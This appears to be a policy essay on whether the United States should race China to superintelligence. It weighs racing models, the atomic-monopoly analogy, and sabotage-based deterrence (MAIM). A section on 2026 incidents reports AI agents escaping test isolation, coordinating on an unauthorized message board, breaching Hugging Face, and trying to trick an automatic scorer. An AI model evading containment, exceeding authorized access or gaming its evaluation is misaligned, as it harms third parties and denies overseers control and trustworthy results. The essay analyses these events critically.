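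The *Foreign Affairs* article concentrates on this interval. RAND calls dominance of the AI frontier "essential but insufficient". According to its summary, private firms and academics will make most AI discoveries, and these will spread rapidly, including to America's rivals. Washington therefore needs a "conversion machine", meaning institutions that can spot a breakthrough, judge its importance and field a new capability before others do. Two cybersecurity firms, for example, used AI to find weaknesses in PHP, software that runs on an estimated 70 percent of the world's websites. A government that learns of such flaws first can repair its own systems, and the repairs remain valuable after everyone else has found the flaws. This is good evidence that a lead is worth having, but since the plan assumes that rivals soon catch up, it does little to show that the lead would be decisive.

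In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes examines how AGI could increase or reduce a state's power. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) lists his five channels: AGI could speed up economic growth and production, increase a state's influence over the world's information, provide new military capabilities, escape its makers' control, and have wider political effects. A state that gets AGI first therefore doesn't automatically become supreme. It has to turn the technology into growth, influence and weapons, and it could lose through one channel what it gains through another. For instance, if the economy grows quickly while millions lose their jobs, the government might be too preoccupied at home to use its new strength abroad.

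Dependence on other countries is another obstacle. Matan Chorev of RAND argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that great powers will find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into dominance, since they will still need outsiders' resources, components and markets. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in frontier models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. These objections are strong against claims about AI slightly better than China's, but weaker against claims about superintelligence, which might find substitutes for scarce materials or run factories with few workers. How much weaker they are depends on how long those substitutions would take.

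The Cipher Brief objects more broadly that AI is a continuous technology with "no single threshold" that confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. This is right about the present, and it counts against the idea that a country could win by crossing some line a week before its rival. But the size of a gap in capability matters more than whether it opened suddenly. Military technology also improved continuously before 1991, and the accumulated gap still decided the Gulf War.

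Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. To impose its will on China, the United States would need to be confident of destroying or disabling almost all of these weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, before China could fire them, because a few surviving warheads could destroy American cities. Superintelligence might eventually give the United States that ability, but no evidence shows that it would do so within a lead of months, so this is for now the weakest step in the argument.

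### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Drexel notes that many of the bomb's developers had expected a lasting advantage.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 helped end the war with Japan. It may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, although nobody can show that Moscow would otherwise have attacked. It did not stop the Soviet Union from establishing communist governments across Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948, and it did not persuade Moscow to accept the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. For most of those years, American leaders had few bombs and little desire for another war.

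Washington also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had given Soviet scientists the American design, and Harris and Harris see much the same danger in today's AI laboratories.

Drexel still considers the Manhattan Project indispensable, because an adversary getting the bomb first would have been catastrophic. But he credits clever diplomacy more than nuclear superiority for the American victory in the Cold War. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, for example, drew the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries. On this reading, the precedent supports keeping a rival from developing superintelligence first, but offers little support for planning to dominate afterward.

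The analogy fails in several ways, two of which help the case for supremacy. First, AI may help build its successor, which an atomic bomb cannot do, so an AI lead could grow while the nuclear lead could only shrink. Second, American leaders could use their nuclear monopoly only by killing vast numbers of people. Harris and Harris want a superintelligence project to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities", whose details they redact, to stabilize the strategic situation. If such tools could halt a rival's program without mass killing, a president would find them much easier to use than the bomb. The rival would also know this and might strike or sabotage first.

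Other differences make an AI monopoly look more fragile. The Soviet Union could steal a bomb design but still had to produce plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a finished AI model needs only the chips to run it. An AI lead is also harder to see. Stokes points out that chips, data centers, power and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so none of them proves that a secret program exists. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* contrasts AGI, whose harms are intangible and uses ambiguous, with physical weapons. The world had seen the atomic bomb's power before anyone tried to bargain with it. A state with a secret superintelligence might have to reveal what the system can do before it could coerce anyone, which would give rivals time to respond.

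### The moral argument

Some advocates care less about American power than about what China would do with the same power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Both men had money at stake. Bessent made the same point to a House committee, saying it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

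Advocates of supremacy worry that a dictatorship with sufficiently advanced AI might never lose power. Dictatorships need soldiers, police officers, censors and informers, and can fall when enough of them stop obeying. AI could do their jobs without having to be persuaded, and could watch everyone at little cost. If the regime also led the world in AI, it could supply other dictators with the same tools and pressure democracies that had no means of resisting. Advocates will accept large risks to prevent this outcome because it might be permanent.

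Current evidence supports the first part of this scenario. Drexel reports that Chinese regulations require frontier AI to "uphold core socialist values", that Chinese companies are experimenting with AI to predict political dissent, and that "smart cities" with Chinese surveillance technology are spreading through the developing world. In an earlier report for CNAS (2025), he listed state power among four areas where the competition has world-altering stakes beyond military and economic advantage. The prediction of permanent dictatorship extrapolates from these trends, but it is not absurd.

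An American lead would not by itself protect freedom, though. Drexel observes that American engineers designed the internet on libertarian principles, and that China turned it into a tool for surveillance and censorship with considerable help from American companies. He thinks the more likely danger is that cheap, authoritarian Chinese AI will fill the world by outselling slightly better American products. A six-month lead at the frontier would do little to prevent this.

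A decisive American advantage would also be dangerous if the wrong Americans controlled it. Segal warns that laboratories with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or exotic weapons to seize power. The government may not be a safe owner either. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, apparently to punish the company, according to Segal. Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. Such safeguards would matter even more if the US had a decisive advantage, because no foreign power could restrain whoever controlled the superintelligence.

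The moral argument therefore supports denying China a decisive advantage much more strongly than it supports the United States acquiring one. The United States could deny China that advantage by keeping a lead, or even by keeping level. But if superintelligence makes some country's dominance unavoidable, a supporter of liberal democracy should prefer that the United States win, provided that people remain in charge. Bauschard questions whether they would if AI were powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. Wang himself now doubts that they would.

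## How racing weakens safety

Human control of a superintelligence depends partly on how much its developers do to control it before they run it. Developers have to test a model, hold it back if the tests go badly, and monitor what it does. These steps take time, staff and compute that could go into building the next model, so a competitor who does less can finish first. If finishing first is very valuable, every developer has a reason to take less care than it would without competitors.

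Racing also weakens safety in less direct ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that it makes the United States and China less likely to cooperate on safety research. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that a secret military program would lose the open research and broad collaboration needed to solve hard technical problems. Even if all developers mean to act responsibly, they will disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic will tend to go first.

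An advocate of racing can reply that AI will do much of the safety research, so faster AI progress will speed up safety too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) answers that racing gives researchers less time to use each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one generation does one unit of safety work a month and the next does two. If each lasts 12 months, they complete 36 units before the third generation arrives. If each lasts six months, they complete only 18, and the third generation is just as dangerous. A racing developer might make up the difference by buying more chips and running more AI safety researchers at once, but the race would also tempt it to use those chips to build better models.

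### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that takes no precautions scores one point more than it would with full safety, but is certain to cause a disaster if it wins.

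Each team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level follows a simple rule, however many teams there are:

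leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The rule gives the highest safety level at which the follower gains nothing by undercutting the leader. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and enmity is 1, so the leader's success is worth nothing to the follower. The follower will then undercut the leader, because it can win with a safety level just below 0.3, which gives it almost a 30 percent chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety to 0.2, so that the follower would have to give up all safety to win. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent.

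If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. The follower then expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win, and it can't get more than 0.2 by taking fewer precautions to overtake it. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure enmity between countries or how to convert a lead of 0.2 into months.

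A larger lead allows more caution and a stronger wish to win allows less, so a policy that increases both may not improve safety. If chip controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. The follower's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be, so American safety depends partly on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. American talk of lasting dominance probably makes that prospect look worse to Beijing.

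Enmity between great powers can be very high. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. The 2013 model doesn't cover enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

### More teams and more information

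The effects of more teams and more information depend on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams is twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
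|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the second-best of five teams is likely to be closer to the leader than the second-best of two. This does not hold when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters far more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

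In this model, information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, has little reason to cut safety slightly, because a slight cut will decide the race only if it happens to be close. Teams that know the race is close will cut safety deeply. Ignorance of all capabilities is never less safe than private or public information, though public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little.

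More recent models weigh against encouraging laboratories to hide their progress from each other, which this result would support if it held in general. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader can gain by slowing down. Between these extremes, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

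In one of their examples from this middle range, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race. The same slowdown would earn the leader more than racing if the rival slowed down in response.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that firms push the technology further when information arrives more slowly, and that every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low.

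The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels only once. They can use information about a rival to decide how much safety to give up, but they can't respond later if the rival stops being careful. The newer assumption, that teams can respond, fits most of the present race better, since laboratories release models every few months and watch each other closely. A final stage in which laboratories raced with secret models would be closer to the 2013 model.

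### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Real teams are more hostile to some rivals than to others, know each other's capabilities only roughly, and adjust their precautions over time. The model also assumes that everyone knows exactly how dangerous each cut in safety is, but a developer who thinks AI is easy to control will cut more without believing it is taking a risk.

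The model treats each team's capability as independent of the others'. In reality, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers, so it may gain less of a lead than it expected. The model also ends when the first AI is finished, which leaves out the risk that a careless team could finish later, even if the winner was careful.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Taking more care might help a team finish first, because customers want reliable AI systems and a laboratory that can't control its systems may have to stop using them, but the model leaves out this possibility. It also has no government that could require every team to take the same precautions.

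*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Participants were paired and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff but raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

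The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would be more careful, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers explored the data further, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, as the 2013 model suggests.

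This is weak support for the model. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the researchers had not planned to test it. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hit everyone. But if the result holds up, showing developers that their rivals are being careful may do more to make them careful than warning them about the danger.

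### Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and under its new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to the rule in the 2013 model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. It is also the clearest evidence from 2026 that competition affects caution, because a company founded to make AI safe changed a written commitment for competitive reasons.

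An incident at OpenAI that July had the opposite effect on the company. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do this.

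OpenAI gave two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, access to records of the models' behavior. Three investigators spent a total of six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

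The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, Forlini reports. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, about a week after the attack peaked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI team had noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know the board existed.

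The incident is strong evidence that control lags behind capability, at least at OpenAI, which built agents that could carry out a large attack before it could contain them or even notice what they were doing. The incident is much weaker evidence that racing was to blame. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and it attributes their behavior to flaws in training, testing and monitoring. Neither investigation shows that OpenAI neglected monitoring to keep up with competitors. The outside investigators could not have determined whether it did, because they examined only the events of July 7 to July 13, a period that OpenAI chose.

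The problem also extends beyond one company. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI responded by locking away the model mainly responsible and delaying its largest training runs. According to its *Path to Astra*, it paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28. On September 20, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions again, Press Trust of India reported. The company then announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

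These decisions probably weakened OpenAI's competitive position. In early September its GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index with 53 points. By the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and OpenAI had postponed the release of Astra's successor. Some of that change would have happened without the pauses, since the leading companies often overtake each other.

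OpenAI's pauses don't fit the 2013 model well, because the company slowed down when its rivals were close. They fit Fudenberg and Koh better, since an attack by its own agents may have convinced OpenAI that the risk was higher than it had thought. The company also had to consider its reputation and a Senate investigation. Despite its new policy, Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. Competition seems to have weakened a promise to take precautions more than the response to an actual failure. This is somewhat reassuring if failures are small enough to recover from, but a laboratory that lost control of a superintelligence might have no chance to respond.

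### When a careful leader makes everyone safer

Some advocates of supremacy accept that racing is dangerous but argue that the United States should race anyway, because someone will build superintelligence first and a careful leader is safer than a careless one. Aschenbrenner makes a version of this argument when he claims that a lead gives the leader time for safety work.

Whether this works depends on how long the lead is compared with the time safety work takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader who rushes has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Eight more months of safety work would cut this to 10 percent, but the work helps little until it is finished. A careless follower has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

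With a ten-month lead, the leader can finish the safety work and still win, so the danger is 10 percent. With a six-month lead, finishing the work would let the follower win, so the leader rushes and the danger is 30 percent. That is still lower than the 50 percent danger if the follower wins, so the leader is right to race if the follower will race regardless. But if both waited eight months, the leader could finish the work and still win, and the danger would be only 10 percent. The case for a careful leader is therefore a much stronger argument against letting China win than against a slowdown that China would match.

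The American lead over China, roughly three to nine months, may not provide enough time for safety work. For an American laboratory, the lead that matters is usually the one over other American laboratories, which is often shorter. OpenAI can't spend six months on safety if Anthropic or Google would overtake it in two, so a national lead provides time for safety work only if American companies slow down together or the government makes them.

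The leader must also actually be careful. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could, by racing, turn China into the careless competitor it was trying to beat.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up. But such fast growth would also leave the developer the least time to understand each new system before a more powerful one replaced it. A six-month lead would then be most valuable to a state seeking dominance, and hardest to give up for safety.

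Finally, even a careful leader faces danger from whoever finishes second. If a careless follower builds its own superintelligence six months later, the leader's caution has only delayed the disaster. To prevent that, the leader would have to share its safety methods and persuade the follower to use them, build defenses that could withstand a rogue superintelligence, or stop the follower's project by force.

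## Sabotage and war between rivals

A state that is losing a race to superintelligence has a reason to attack while it still can if its leaders expect the winner to dominate them. Katzke and Futerman use this point against the case for racing. They grant that case's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, a Chinese or Russian government would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence.

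Superintelligence would be decisive only if it neutralized China's nuclear deterrent, so China would have to act before the system was ready. It would target data centers and chip factories, and could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might expect the war to stay limited, because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Since Taiwan makes the leading chips, a rival could slow the US project by attacking factories there rather than on American soil, though data centers that already had their chips would keep running.

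A rival that can steal US technology has less need to attack the laboratories developing it, but theft also lets the rival keep pace, so the United States gains little from sprinting ahead. If the laboratories are secure, force may be the rival's only remaining option. Tight security might also mean moving the researchers and chips to one guarded site, which an enemy could destroy in a single attack.

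Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around the danger of war. The United States could hide its project, but power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Its rivals might think they could win the race, but the race would have to be so close that nobody had time for safety. Or its rivals might not have "woken up" to superintelligence, in which case, Katzke and Futerman argue, the United States has no reason to race. They conclude that each side would do better to hold back if it could be confident that the other was holding back too.

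The evidence that leaders would behave this way comes mostly from war games and policy exercises. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. This is weak evidence about real leaders, because people in exercises risk nothing, but it suggests that belief in a decisive advantage matters as much as the advantage itself.

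### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see the same danger but think it could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which a state that attacked would itself be destroyed.

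A bid for "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over other states, triggers sabotage. Rivals have reason to stop such a bid whether they expect it to succeed or to end in a loss of control. The most alarming step would be to hand AI research over entirely to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Data centers that only run consumer services should not provoke an attack.

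Sabotage can take many forms, which Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange as a ladder:

- Espionage, such as reading a laboratory's internal messages or hacking its employees' phones.
- Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, corrupting its training or making chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
- Physical strikes on the same targets.
- Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centers at once and threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

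Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the superpowers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. They cite two precedents for preventive attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, even though neither target could yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The precedents show that people consider preventive attacks on a rising rival, but that governments hesitate to carry them out.

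Such a standoff could easily go wrong, so Hendrycks and his co-authors propose ways to steady it. States would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that none mistook a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They would build better cyberweapons to reduce the need for missiles, and put large data centers far from cities. They would also open their facilities to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was building a forbidden model.

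One odd proposal is that states agree not to fortify their data centers. It is modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and his co-authors intend the standoff to be temporary, and hope it will delay superintelligence until states agree on ways to verify each other's behavior.

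### When sabotage pays

A rational state attacks a rival's project if

chance that sabotage works × chance that the rival would dominate × loss if it did > cost of retaliation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage has a 0.6 chance of working and the rival has a 0.3 chance of dominating if left alone. The state considering sabotage would lose 100 if the rival dominated and 10 if the rival retaliated. The expected benefit of attacking is 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18, which is more than 10, so the state attacks. If the rival hardens its data centers and cuts the chance that sabotage works to 0.2, the expected benefit falls to 6 and the state does not attack.

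Deterrence also requires the leader to expect the attack and prefer to give up its bid. Suppose that the leader would gain 100 from dominating, and that it also puts its chance of doing so at 0.3 and its loss from a fight at 10. If its bid has a 0.4 chance of surviving sabotage, pressing on has an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12, which is again more than the 10 it would lose. So the leader presses on and the rival attacks, even though both foresaw the conflict.

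| Chance that sabotage works | Rival's benefit from attacking | Leader's benefit from pressing on under attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 24 | No attack, and the race continues |
| 0.6 | 18 | 12 | The rival attacks and the leader presses on |
| 0.8 | 24 | 6 | The leader gives up its bid |

With these numbers, MAIM keeps the peace only if sabotage works more than two-thirds of the time. If it works less than one-third of the time, the threat is not credible. Between those rates, the two governments fight even though both are acting rationally. This middle range exists whenever the two sides' combined losses from fighting (20 here) are smaller than the expected stake (30).

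Whether sabotage is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how bad retaliation would be. If a missile strike might lead to nuclear war and each side rated the resulting harm at 50, the rival would not attack even if sabotage were certain to work. A covert cyberattack rated at only 1 would be worth trying even with a small chance of success. The inequality thus supports using the lower rungs of the ladder, and the upper ones only when a government is close to certain that it faces subjugation.

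The inequality overstates the case for sabotage by treating success as final. A wrecked training run probably delays a rich country by months, and the attacker may have to strike again. Computer worms damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2010 without ending its enrichment program. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in a simple game between the United States and China, although the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable.

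### Unclear lines and false alarms

Michael Mazarr of RAND, one of MAIM's most thorough critics, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that no obvious threshold separates a tolerable AI project from one that justifies an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states can set out an escalation ladder in advance and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But an agreed ladder would help a government predict only how its rival might respond, not which project would provoke the response. AI has been taking over AI research gradually, and any percentage of automation that a rival declared intolerable would be arbitrary and hard to measure.

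AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two ways monitoring can fail. A state may miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or it may mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it. If bids for dominance are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 2 percent of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Over 1,000 years they would detect 18 bids and raise 98 false alarms, so only about 16 percent of alarms would be real.

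If we put that 16 percent into the inequality and assume that every real bid would end in domination, the benefit of attacking after an alarm is just under 10, so a calm government would do nothing. This undermines deterrence, since the leader knows that its rival has good reason to doubt the rival's own intelligence. A frightened government might still attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Of the measures Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, inspections would help most with this problem, but a state planning a secret bid would be the least likely to admit inspectors.

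### Hidden projects and sudden progress

Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because without nuclear weapons neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Hendrycks and his co-authors respond mainly to the idea of burying data centers. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals would have years to sabotage the site before it opened.

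MAIM is more plausible as a check on a Manhattan Project for AI than on the gradual progress of a dozen companies. American AI as a whole is spread over many commercial data centers, and Mazarr is surely right that no conventional attack could eliminate it. A Manhattan Project would be more exposed, since it would probably gather the best chips and researchers in a few places. Hendrycks and his co-authors picture such a project as a desert compound that satellites could easily observe.

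The threat could also fail if a state reached superintelligence before its rival struck, because, as Mazarr points out, that state might be able to block the strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that rivals would act before a project neared completion. But the earlier a state attacks, the less evidence it has that the project is dangerous, and the more likely it is to start a war over one that posed no threat.

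Mazarr expects no sudden leap. He thinks superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", arrive in some fields long before others, and take years to turn into factories or weapons. In that case, neither side could gain absolute dominance at any single moment, so neither would have much reason to attack. He and Hendrycks disagree more about how the technology will develop than about deterrence. If AI comes to greatly accelerate AI research, Mazarr's argument no longer holds. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* reports that specialists disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the speed of the race.

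### Escalation to war

Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would survive an attack. A leader who fears a first strike can wait, because missile submarines would survive to retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike itself the threat, so a leader who waits may lose everything. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) expects both governments to want to avoid a war that begins with a misunderstanding, but this shared aim helps little if each thinks it is running out of time.

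Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks on data centers will probably be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes with them, so hackers can disguise sabotage as an ordinary failure and spare both governments a public crisis. But sabotage that stays secret can't deter anyone, because a laboratory that blames a bad training run on bad luck will try again. To deter further attempts, the attacker has to let the victim know who did it, and the victim's government must then decide whether to retaliate.

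### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would make American AI hard to cripple. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could survive a bad surprise and still have choices. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. In an interview that RAND (2026) published in September, they compared the transition to shooting unmapped rapids, where governments have limited influence over the current, can't see far ahead, and mainly have to keep the boat upright.

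The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack would destroy its weapons before it could use them, which put pressure on leaders to fire first in a crisis. By the late 1960s both had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, and crises became less intense. Frelinger wants a similar margin for error with AI, because leaders who can absorb a blow don't have to treat every alarming report as a reason for war. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has much in common with Frelinger's approach. He would add formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI progress, and he would hide, disperse and harden parts of the American AI system.

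These plans conflict directly with MAIM, which works only while data centers stay vulnerable. Both sides appeal to the Cold War, when stability depended on protected weapons and exposed cities. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat data centers like the cities, which a state should leave open to attack as a guarantee of good behavior. Frelinger and Mueller treat the AI ecosystem more like the weapons, which a state should protect so that it never has to panic. The comparison with weapons fits AI that a country needs for its defense and economy, while the comparison with cities fits a project whose success would leave other countries defenseless. But the same building could house both kinds of AI, and a rival could not easily tell which it was looking at.

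Hardening is also risky while it is incomplete. In the table above, protection that cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 0.8 to 0.2 changes the outcome from deterrence to an unopposed race, but protection that cuts it only to 0.6 changes the outcome to an attack. A rival that sees the work under way may strike before it is finished. Hiding American AI from missiles also hides it from Chinese analysts who might otherwise have been reassured. Resilience looks most attractive where it doesn't protect a bid for dominance, such as in strengthening power grids, hospitals and communications against AI-assisted attacks from any source.

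### What a sprint would invite

China has little reason to bomb American data centers at present. It is only months behind, it gains a great deal from copying, and attacking the American homeland would risk nuclear war. Mazarr notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment when China would be at a profound disadvantage. China is therefore likely to respond to American progress with more espionage, and possibly some quiet sabotage.

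The better an American sprint went, the more reason Beijing would have to use force. A growing lead would make American dominance more likely, tighter security would make theft harder, and concentrating the chips would make sabotage easier. Advocates of supremacy therefore have to weigh the benefits of a decisive lead against the danger of the months just before it arrives, when a rival would know it was coming and might still be able to stop it.

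China has less reason to attack if it doesn't believe that superintelligence is near. The first claim that Wildeford attributes to MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that superintelligence leads to world domination, and a rival that rejects this claim has nothing to deter. If Beijing puts the chance of American dominance at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the benefit of attacking in the original example falls from 18 to 6. Washington might still want to race so that it could finish before China started, although Katzke and Futerman say it would have no reason to. A sprint against an unconcerned rival would also carry the least risk of war.

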